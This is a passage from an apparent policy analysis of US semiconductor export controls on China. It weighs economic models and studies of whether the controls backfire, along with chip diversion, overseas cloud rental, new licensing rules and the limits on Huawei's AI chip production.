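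His model starts with a single supplier of some input and two identical customers. Two weaker rivals make a similar input and could enter the market if they improved it. Entry is costly for both the rival, which has to upgrade its product, and the customer, which has to adapt its factory to an input that is still inferior. A bigger upgrade costs the rival more but reduces how much the customer has to adapt.

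Before any ban, no rival enters because the leading supplier could always undercut a newcomer, which would then never recover its investment. A customer can threaten to pay for a rival's upgrade itself. If the threat is believable, the leader cuts its price, keeping its monopoly but earning less from it.

Then the leader's government forbids it to sell to one of the customers. The leader can no longer answer a rival's offer with a better one, so the banned customer and a rival share the cost of the upgrade and start trading. By the time the government lifts the ban, the customer and the rival have already paid for the upgrade. The rival will now sell at any price that covers its running costs, which are zero in the model. The leader earns nothing from the customer it lost and less from the other customer, which can now also buy from the rival.

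If the customer has to pay for everything, a rival is viable, in Park's term, when

yearly profit with the rival ÷ (1 − β) > cost of the rival's upgrade + cost of adapting the factory

Here β is the value today of one unit of profit next year. If β is 0.9, a profit of 10 every year is worth 100 today.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the customer earns 6 a year when it buys from the leader. With the rival's cheaper input it would earn 10 a year, but only after investing 70. During a ban it earns nothing unless it invests. Each entry is the value today of all future profits minus any investment.

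| Situation | Wait for the leader | Invest in the rival |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 60 | 30 |
| Ban of one year | 54 | 30 |
| Ban of seven years | 29 | 30 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 30 |
| Permanent ban, investment costs 150 | 0 | −50 |

The customer waits if it expects a short ban and invests if it expects a long one. Park reaches the same conclusion, which contradicts the common view that sanctions work better the longer they last. In the last row, the technology gap is so large that investing never pays, so the ban denies the customer the input.

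### Which assumptions carry the result

Park's model leaves out delay: investment takes effect immediately, so the banned customer never goes without the product. If the rival needed fifteen years to catch up, the leader's government might consider the ban a success even if the leader later lost the market. Park judges the outcome by companies' profits, though he accepts that governments may tolerate some losses for security.

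He also assumes that an inferior input raises production costs but does not make the final product worse. That assumption fits industrial chemicals better than lithography. A factory with a coarser machine fits fewer transistors on each chip, and the chip uses more power, which buyers notice.

The assumption that production costs nothing also matters, and Park calls it a big one. If production is costly, a ban hurts the leader less because it can look for other customers. But if unit costs fall as a company makes more, as is usual in the chip industry, a ban gives the rival the orders it needs to lower its costs. These effects work in opposite directions, and Park does not calculate which is stronger.

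The claim that the damage is permanent is weaker than it appears. In a footnote, Park expects that real rivals would eventually lose the market again, because the leader has better technology and lower costs. The Chinese government may prevent this, for instance by enforcing its rule that chip factories buy at least half of their equipment locally. Its policy might then keep the old trade from returning even if the market would have restored it.

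Park also considers what happens if the leader and the possible rivals cooperate. The banned customer then loses all its profit for as long as the ban lasts, so a government that wants its ban to work has to keep out nearly every viable rival. It can do so through mergers and partnerships between companies, or by paying other governments to join. Allied governments can keep Tokyo Electron out of the Chinese market, but no coalition can keep out a Chinese toolmaker such as Naura, so against Chinese rivals the allies can rely only on the technology gap.

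The gap is widest in EUV lithography, so the model gives little reason to expect the EUV control to backfire soon. It gives more reason to worry about etching and deposition tools, where Chinese companies are close behind. In either case, the Chinese government may value independence for its own sake. If it valued independence at more than 50, it would pay for an investment that loses 50 in the table.

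### Models in which controls pay

Economists have also built models in which a dominant state gains from controls. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that restricting exports may be the dominant state's best policy even if it reduces the value of its own companies, as Crosignani and colleagues summarise it. They also model how other countries protect themselves against coercion. In *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman find that comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could leave the country that imposes them better off, according to Bonnet and colleagues.

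These results don't refute Park's, because the state in their model may find the company losses in his worth accepting. Whether controls backfire depends heavily on what the modeller thinks the government wants. In *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a working paper on when unilateral controls are the best policy, the American government would have no motive for controls if it cared only about consumption, so the case for them has to rest on something else, such as national security. Choosing between the models takes evidence about how fast the target can replace what it loses.

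### Japan's restrictions on South Korea in 2019

Park designed his model around Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. He writes that South Korean chipmakers then got the chemicals from companies new to the market, which undermined the Japanese monopoly. He gives no figures for how much trade moved or how much later returned. He also calls the measure a ban, although Japan required individual licences.

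The World Bank analysis found that Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. Those companies kept their customers, but the Japanese government lost some of its power to cut off the supply. If Japan wanted to keep that power over South Korea's chipmakers, its controls seem to have backfired more on the government than on the companies.

Expecting the same result with lithography would be risky, because other companies could already make similar chemicals and South Korea's chipmakers are very large customers. Park considers a backfire most likely when the target is a very large global company, since it can afford to bring a new supplier up to standard.

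### What the European study found

Bonnet and colleagues tried to separate the effect of American controls from other changes in the chip trade. They used monthly export data for 32 product categories in the chip supply chain from January 2017 to August 2024. The exporters were the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. For each exporter, they compared exports of restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and with exports of unrestricted chip products to China. They counted only controls that applied to all Chinese buyers, so they left out the Entity List.

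American chip exports to China fell by about 22 per cent relative to these comparisons, though the estimate is only weakly significant. American equipment exports did not change significantly. Equipment exports from the other suppliers rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.45 billion a year. The EU's exports rose by 139 per cent, Singapore's by 94 per cent and Japan's by 65 per cent, while Taiwan's fell by 38 per cent. Most of the effect came after the rules of late 2023, and it took about eight months to build up.

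Bonnet and colleagues conclude that American controls did not reduce China's overall access to equipment but changed where it came from. The finding on overall access is well supported for the period they studied. The claim that the controls shifted China's purchases to other suppliers is harder to accept, because American equipment exports did not measurably fall and so left no visible gap for others to fill. American companies might have sold even more without the controls, but Chinese factories were also stockpiling and expanding. If those factories particularly wanted the kinds of tools that Washington restricted, the method would wrongly count some of that demand as an effect of the controls. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for demand shocks in broader groups of products, their estimate fell from 66 per cent to about 37 per cent.

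Bonnet and colleagues also found no large or lasting decline in Chinese chip production. China's share of world output rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023, which they link to new factories that the government had long planned. Chinese exports of the restricted kinds of product fell, so the extra chips probably went to domestic buyers. But these figures combine all chips, including the older ones that the controls deliberately exempted, so a collapse or a boom in advanced production might not show up in them. They acknowledge that testing whether the controls held back Chinese technology would require production data for each generation of chip.

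### What controls cost American suppliers

The losses of American companies are better documented. Crosignani and colleagues compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers went onto a US control list with similar companies whose customers did not. The 156 suppliers in their stock market sample together lost about $130 billion of market value. Revenue fell by 8.6 per cent, employment by 6.6 per cent, and operating profit by a quarter of its usual level. Banks also lent these companies less and charged them more.

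The suppliers also withdrew from China more than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared that those customers would pass goods on or end up on a list. Controls aimed at only a few named companies may therefore hurt many others.

The listed Chinese companies formed more relationships with domestic suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. This shows that they found replacements, but not how good the replacements were, because a factory that swaps an American etching tool for a worse Chinese one still has the same number of suppliers.

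The study covers many industries and ends before the latest equipment rules had much effect, so its figures do not show how much toolmakers lost. The figures are also costs in the first table's sense, and would contribute to a backfire only if they weakened American technology more than the controls weakened China's.

### Whether Chinese companies innovate more

Researchers have used several methods to measure how Chinese companies respond to American controls, and their results conflict. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effects, from a 2007 American rule on goods that could help the Chinese military. Officials first proposed restricting 77 categories of product, then dropped 18 after a review. This let Liu and colleagues compare Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported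 only the dropped ones.

Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent from their earlier average, and imports of the same products from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent. Other countries therefore did not make up the loss, in contrast to what Bonnet and colleagues found for chip tools. The affected companies raised their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Their domestic suppliers applied for more than four times as many patents related to the restricted goods.

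The comparison is good but imperfect. Officials chose which products to restrict partly for their military value, and the Chinese government may have put more money into the same products for the same reason. Companies that spend more on research because they lost imports may still be worse off than if they had kept them, but China gains protection from the next restriction. Liu and colleagues argue that such innovation can erode the power of the country that imposes controls, which is the most convincing explanation of how controls could backfire in the long run.

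Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, also found an increase in research spending and patent applications among companies that Washington put on the Entity List. Their sample was companies traded on Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. But *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that although American lists raised Chinese companies' research intensity by 16.58 per cent the following year, they had little or even a negative effect on what the research produced. Government subsidies explain part of the extra spending.

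*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found less innovation, not more, among companies connected with the Entity List. The researchers matched 182 of these companies to similar unlisted ones and followed their patents up to 2021. The listed companies produced fewer patents, and other inventors cited those patents less. The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors before, and companies that already held many patents had a smaller decline.

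| Study | American control | Research spending | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on military uses | Up 49% | Up 41% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List | Up | Up |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Entity lists | Intensity up 17% | Little or negative effect on innovation output |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Not reported | Fewer and less cited |

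Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Chinese companies seem to spend more on research after losing access to American goods, but to get less from it if they also lose American colleagues. Cao and colleagues adjusted for how often other inventors cited each patent, which matters because a company can file many patents of little value. They also found a modest rise in patenting in fields that supply technology to the restricted ones, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding about domestic suppliers.

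None of the four studies isolates chipmaking tools after October 2022. Replacing a machine part is much easier than replacing an EUV machine, so an average across many industries is weak evidence about either.

### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, Hindustan Times reports. Chinese factories were also buying foreign tools heavily for much of this period, which would have held that share down, so Chinese toolmakers' sales probably grew even faster than their share.

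The controls probably contributed to this, but subsidies were rising too, and the estimate does not separate tools that Washington restricts from tools it doesn't. A useful test would be whether the local share grew faster for restricted tools. If it grew equally fast for both, the Chinese government's own policy would be the more likely cause, although companies might also switch to local versions of unrestricted tools early to avoid future controls.

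The average hides large differences between types of equipment. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may process fewer wafers an hour and Chinese companies would struggle to make enough of them quickly. It does not rate Chinese lithography as highly. SMIC still makes Huawei's AI processors on ASML's DUV machines even though many of the chips fail, which suggests that it cannot buy a better machine at home. Bernstein's David Dai thinks that Chinese chipmakers have reached the limit of their equipment and "are not able to shrink any more".

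On this evidence, the controls have so far held in lithography, while Chinese companies are catching up in other tools. Park's model roughly predicts this pattern from the size of the technology gaps. Whether or not the controls caused the change, the American lead in etching and deposition may provide less leverage in 2030 than it did in 2022.

### Whether lost sales starve research

Toolmakers fund research with their income from China, so critics predict that controls will eventually slow the companies they are supposed to keep ahead. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimated for ITIF that American companies would lose about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year after a complete break with China, and argued that this would leave them less to invest in research.

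That is a model of a hypothetical break far more drastic than any current control. Long estimates that South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would together gain about $62 billion, while mainland Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion. Most of the revenue American companies lost would therefore go to companies in allied countries that were still free to sell. If those allies joined the controls, their companies could not capture much of that revenue, and their research budgets would come under pressure.

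CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* tested the prediction on 30 large semiconductor companies. It grouped the companies by whether they had told investors that controls affected them, then compared each group's research spending in the two years before and after controls were imposed. After Washington listed Huawei in 2019, both affected and unaffected companies spent about 30 per cent more. After the October 2022 controls, the affected companies spent 68 per cent more and the others 27 per cent more.

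The predicted cuts did not happen, but this does not show that the controls were harmless. Washington restricted the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them just as demand for both took off, so the affected companies were the ones that gained most from the AI boom, as CSIS points out. The prediction is also about companies that lose Chinese sales, but by 2024 the American toolmakers depended more on China than before.

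Crosignani and colleagues found that the suppliers they studied lost revenue and cut jobs but did not significantly reduce their capital spending. This suggests that managers protect long-term investment when sales fall, although capital spending is not the same as research spending. But Bonnet and colleagues cite research in which American suppliers of restricted products became less innovative. Cao and colleagues also found that American companies with Chinese research partners patented less after Washington listed companies in their field, although lost collaboration may explain this better than lost income.

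The MATCH Act would be a harder test of the prediction that controls backfire. If ASML lost the 19 per cent of its revenue that now comes from China and found no other buyers, it would have to raise the share of revenue it spends on research by nearly a quarter to keep its research budget the same. A company with ASML's monopoly could probably afford that. The prediction is more plausible for Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials, which depend more on China and have real competitors.

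### What would happen if servicing stopped

Supporters of a servicing ban expect quick results. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the ASML and Tokyo Electron machines in China's advanced factories would stop working within a year without the makers' engineers.

The same article gives good reasons to doubt this. Most of the engineers are Chinese and were hired in China, and some work for local subcontractors. If ASML left, a chip factory could offer them higher salaries to keep repairing the same machines. But ASML sends some specialists from the Netherlands for particular jobs, so local staff might not be able to do everything.

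Parts would be a bigger problem than people. A DUV machine's laser, for example, wears out and needs replacing. The usual suppliers are ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, and it is unclear whether the MATCH Act would still let them supply a restricted factory. Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many parts. Lenses and precision stages would presumably be harder to copy than pumps and valves. A factory with many similar machines could also strip some for parts to keep the others running, but its output would gradually fall.

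Since October 2022, American companies have generally been unable to service tools in China's advanced factories, yet four years later SMIC is still making AI processors. This counts against the idea that a factory stops within a year of losing a toolmaker's support. It does not settle what would happen if lithography tools lost support, because ASML and Tokyo Electron have continued to service their machines. Chinese factories have also had years to learn to manage without American support, while a new ban could cut off the remaining support much faster.

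A servicing ban could also help a Chinese competitor. A lithography veteran who uses the pseudonym Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own lithography machines, would probably take over servicing ASML's. It could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and study their data. This is one expert's forecast, and Chinese companies can already take apart machines they own. But a factory would be more willing to let a local company experiment on its machines once ASML stopped repairing them, and ASML's engineers would no longer be there to notice.

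The most likely result is a slow, uneven decline in output, which could still be valuable to Washington. The controls could backfire if Chinese companies learned to make the critical parts before the machines wore out, but that is very hard to predict from current evidence.

### The effect on ordinary chips

A ban on new DUV machines would affect far more than AI. China makes most of the world's 28-nanometre chips, and the ban would keep it from expanding that production, so carmakers and electronics companies everywhere would face a tighter market. Older kinds of memory chip need the same machines. According to Hindustan Times, memory prices have been soaring, and the industry was counting on new Chinese supply to bring them down.

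Chipmakers in other countries could buy the machines barred from China, and some Western officials would welcome more of these chips being made outside China. But a new factory typically takes years to start producing, and its owners would need to believe the restrictions would last. Until new factories were producing chips, buyers in the countries that imposed the ban would pay part of its cost.

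The existing controls may have pushed Chinese companies to invest in older chips, because they limit only advanced production. The new factories of 2023 fit this explanation, although the Chinese government had planned many of them before the controls began. A ban on all immersion machines would stop that expansion, but it would also give every Chinese maker of ordinary chips, including those with no military ties, a reason to help a Chinese lithography company succeed.

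## How controls change where China gets its computing power

Chinese AI companies get computing power from four sources: foreign chips bought legally, foreign chips that reach China in breach of the controls, computing rented from data centres abroad, and chips made in China. Equipment controls limit the last of these. A company that loses one source will usually look to the others, so the controls may have reduced China's computing power or may only have changed where it comes from.

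Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, an Nvidia processor from 2022. The unit ignores memory, so it overstates the performance of some Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C comes close to the H100 in arithmetic but has slower memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*.

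ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from all four sources at about 2.7 million of these units. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and cloud access. A colleague at ChinaTalk then estimated how much computing China's AI companies need, without seeing Zakaria's figure, and got 2.8 million. The colleague admits that this method involved more guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong by a similar amount.

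Different controls act on each source, and each depends on help from different states.

| Source | Main American controls | Other states that must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | Licences for AI chips | Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips; China, which must let them in |
| Diverted chips | Licences for other destinations, prosecutions | Malaysia, Singapore and other transit countries |
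| Computing rented abroad | The November 2026 rule on data centres | The countries that host the data centres |
| Chips made in China | Controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment | South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |

### Legal sales of the H20 and H200

For several years Nvidia sold chips legally in China by making slower versions that stayed within the American limits. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that most of the Nvidia chips in China were these slower models, the H800 and the H20. When the Trump administration reopened H20 sales in August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue, but it sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter.

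Nvidia's Chinese revenue grew from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, but China's share of its total revenue fell because sales elsewhere grew much faster. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) describes the fall in share, from 26 per cent in 2021 to 7.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, as a collapse in Nvidia's Chinese business.

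In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much faster chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into its rules a month later with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below limits on both memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The TPP limit is 21,000, and an H200 scores about 16,000. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change cut the performance gap between controlled and exportable chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

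Under the new policy, an exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and it may send China at most half as many of the chips as it ships to customers in the United States. An American laboratory tests samples before export. The application must name remote users from China, Russia, Iran and a few other places. Chips from Taiwan pass through the United States on the way to China, so the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff on them. The easier policy covers only users inside China, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

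The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the H200 was too useful to sell to China. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

But China has imported few H200s, because its own government restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were being held in Hong Kong until they were permitted to enter the mainland. If all of them entered, they would add about 600,000 H100-equivalents, since the H200 and H100 are equally fast at arithmetic.

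The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If that had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far too little for a processor of this class. Nvidia may have recorded most of the sales in other quarters, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, but CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* quotes an analyst who thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators about its compliance. Legal sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China have therefore almost ended, although the January 2026 US policy still allows them.

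### Diverted chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of the controls by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. The low end of the range is close to what indictments and news investigations already document, so it is a fairly safe minimum. The high end is much less certain because it depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

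Epoch AI also says the documented amount, nearly 300,000, is about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made at home. This implies that those two sources had supplied about 1.2 million in total.

Trade statistics also suggest large-scale diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs services can record the same goods differently, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

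An indictment that led to an arrest in October 2026 alleges that one American business diverted more than $300 million of servers. *5G CATS* (2026), an engineering paper on tracking chips, notes that investigators reconstructed such criminal cases from records months or years later. Sales of this kind are already illegal, so a stricter American rule on exports to China would do little to stop them. Stopping them would depend more on what officials in the transit countries inspect and whether they share what they find.

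### Renting chips in other countries

As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy these chips but could apparently rent them in data centres abroad. Some of the chips probably went on to China, but Chinese companies have less reason to smuggle chips they can legally rent.

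The amount of computing Chinese companies rent is the least certain of the four. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies without cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the computing set aside for leading American AI developers leaves about 9 million for rent. This is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could be renting, since they compete for it with customers everywhere else.

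Comparing two totals gives a rough estimate of how much computing power China rents. Zakaria's total of 2.7 million includes cloud computing, while Epoch AI's figures for legal, diverted and Chinese-made chips add up to nearly 1.9 million. Much of the difference of about 800,000 could be rented computing, but the two estimates use different methods and perhaps different dates, so the true amount could easily be half or twice as much.

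### The AI Diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control overseas computing by rationing chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers, which Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closest partners | The United States and 18 allies | Unlimited |
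| Middle | Most others, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | A standard national allowance of 790 million TPP, or up to double that for governments that gave security commitments |
| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia and others | Presumption of denial |

The standard allowance would have let a middle-tier country obtain about 49,000 H100s. A company there could get more by meeting American security standards. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculates that one certified company could obtain over six times its country's standard allowance. The rule therefore gave data centre operators a strong reason to adopt American safeguards and reconsider their Chinese business.

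The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, which took a year and a half to arrive. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that the same announcement warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked breaking American export controls.

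In the meantime, the older controls on Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied, but exporters were unsure whether Washington would enforce them. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said it would, which made clear that a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre in, say, Malaysia. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. The guidance also did not restrict much of the rental business, because a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

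### The rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that the data centre gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP, the computing power of about 750 H100s. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.

BIS counts linked data centres together and looks beyond the direct customer. If a Singaporean company trains a model for a Chinese one, for example, the computing counts as Chinese use, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also applies to chips already delivered. A data centre in Thailand that takes on a large Chinese customer next year will need American permission, and data centres already serving such customers have 90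 days to get it. BIS will consider applications case by case.

The rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or posts, such as those on shopping sites and social media. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exception by requiring licences for these systems after 90 days.

The rule could still miss some large customers because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, a customer can divide its computing among several providers. Training one large model across unconnected sites would be harder than on a single cluster, but a company could run many copies of a finished model across those sites.

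The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new authority. BIS now says that its 2023 rules already prohibited exporting chips to other countries to provide computing to Chinese companies. If a court agreed, operators who followed the earlier advice could have been breaking the rules for three years.

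The bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China were running at less than $10 billion a year before Nvidia stopped them. If Jefferies is roughly right, the overseas data centres affected by the rules were a much larger market than China. Kress replied that demand already exceeded supply, so Nvidia would lose no revenue overall.

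### The AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts

Congress may add two laws to these rules, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put both in the same pending defence bill as the MATCH Act.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, Eastland reports. Trump already opposes such sales, so the bill would mainly prevent him from allowing them before mid-2028 if he changed his mind. Officials could presumably still license the H200, which is a generation older. The bill also has provisions against remote access by Chinese companies, which might give the November rule a stronger legal basis.

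Under an earlier version, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing certain sales, and Congress could block them with a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president could veto that resolution, so Congress would need large majorities to stop a sale he wanted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January.

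The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor the exporter's inventory. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But at the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can show American auditors where its processors are. Tracking would help investigators notice diversion sooner. It would do less about renting, because a chip's location does not identify who is using it. Tracking also could not easily be added to chips already in China.

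### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 Ascend 910 processors in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumes much higher output, with 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 4 and then 2 per cent, because Nvidia is also making more and faster chips.

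Other estimates for 2026 are similar or lower. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The Institute for Progress, cited by Feith in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, estimates that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much as the whole United States. CFR and the Institute for Progress both argue for strict controls, but Epoch AI's independent estimate is also low.

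The equipment controls contribute to this by keeping SMIC on DUV lithography, with the low yield that Hindustan Times reports. The effect on wafers is easy to calculate:

wafers needed = good chips wanted ÷ (candidate chips per wafer × yield)

If each wafer has room for 60 chips, making one million working chips takes about 41,700 wafers at SMIC's yield of about 40 per cent, compared with 20,800 at the usual 80 per cent.

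But wafers probably don't limit Huawei now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027. A third of the 2026 capacity would produce nearly 5.8 million good chips a year even at the low yield. Some processors use two of these chips, but there would still be enough for more processors than CFR's generous assumption for the year.

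Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Washington put under export controls in December 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of nearly 4 per cent includes stockpiled foreign HBM, smuggled HBM and slower substitutes. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. For now, South Korea's cooperation matters at least as much as the Netherlands', because SK Hynix and Samsung could relieve the shortage much faster than Chinese memory makers can.

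Epoch AI expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to ease by 2030 as Chinese production grows. The main limit would then be Huawei's slower processors, which Epoch AI expects to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's. How fast Chinese HBM production grows depends partly on the chipmaking equipment that memory makers have stockpiled and can keep running.

### Did the controls cut the total or move it?

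Much of China's computing has moved. Data centres in Southeast Asia provide computing power that Chinese companies might otherwise have owned at home, and smuggled chips provide perhaps a third of the computing power inside China. Anyone who judges the controls by Nvidia's official sales to China will overestimate their effect.

China probably also has less computing power in total than it would have had without the controls. In 2021, before the controls, China provided 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. If Chinese companies had bought the same share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, they would have had about 5 million, nearly twice ChinaTalk's estimate of China's actual total from all sources.

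That comparison is rough, partly because Nvidia's 2021 revenue includes graphics cards for games. Even without controls, American technology companies' spending on AI might have reduced China's share, and Beijing might have restricted imports. These factors make the true reduction smaller than the comparison suggests, but they would have to be very large to eliminate it. When TSMC can't make enough chips to meet demand, the chips China doesn't get go to China's competitors, so the controls can widen the American lead without reducing world supply.

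Moving computing abroad has also given Washington more power over it. In November American officials could order overseas operators to seek licences within 90 days, but they have no comparable way to switch off a chip in Shenzhen. The Chinese army would also have good reason to keep secret work off a foreign cloud. Computing in Malaysia is therefore less worrying than the same amount in China if the aim is to limit China's military. The difference matters less if the aim is to slow Chinese AI in general, since a company can train a commercial model in either place.

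The November rule will test how easily Chinese companies can switch sources again. Smuggling could increase, though smugglers took several years to bring in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s. Huawei cannot quickly replace much of the rented computing power while it is short of memory chips. The quickest replacement might be the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, if Beijing lets them in.

### Do chip bans help Huawei?

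Some American officials supported H200 sales to China because they feared that a complete ban would help Chinese chipmakers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they reasoned that Chinese companies would have less reason to pay for the development of a Chinese chip if they could buy a good American one, while the United States would still withhold its newest chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument.

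There is some evidence for this. Chinese processors already compete for inference (running finished models), which doesn't require them to match Nvidia as closely as training does. Once a company has adapted its software to Huawei's chips, Huawei can also sell it the next generation more easily. Kyungtae Park's model, in which banned customers invest in a rival, fits this case fairly well because Chinese AI chip designers are much closer to matching Nvidia than any Chinese company is to matching ASML.

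However, Huawei already has more demand than it can supply. As long as a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits its output, another large order mostly adds to its backlog. A ban can still raise Huawei's prices and encourage investors, but the memory factories they fund will take years to build. The argument that bans help Chinese chips is therefore much stronger for 2030 than for 2026.

Allowing sales has not done much to reduce demand for Chinese chips either. Nvidia sold few H20s after Washington allowed their sale again, and the Chinese government held back H200 imports. According to *The Nvidia H200 export saga*, regulators considered making companies buy Chinese processors as a condition of importing American ones. Such a policy would protect Huawei whether Washington bans sales or allows them. It would also let companies use Nvidia chips for work that Huawei's cannot yet do,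 so American sales could help China's AI developers without hurting its chipmakers.

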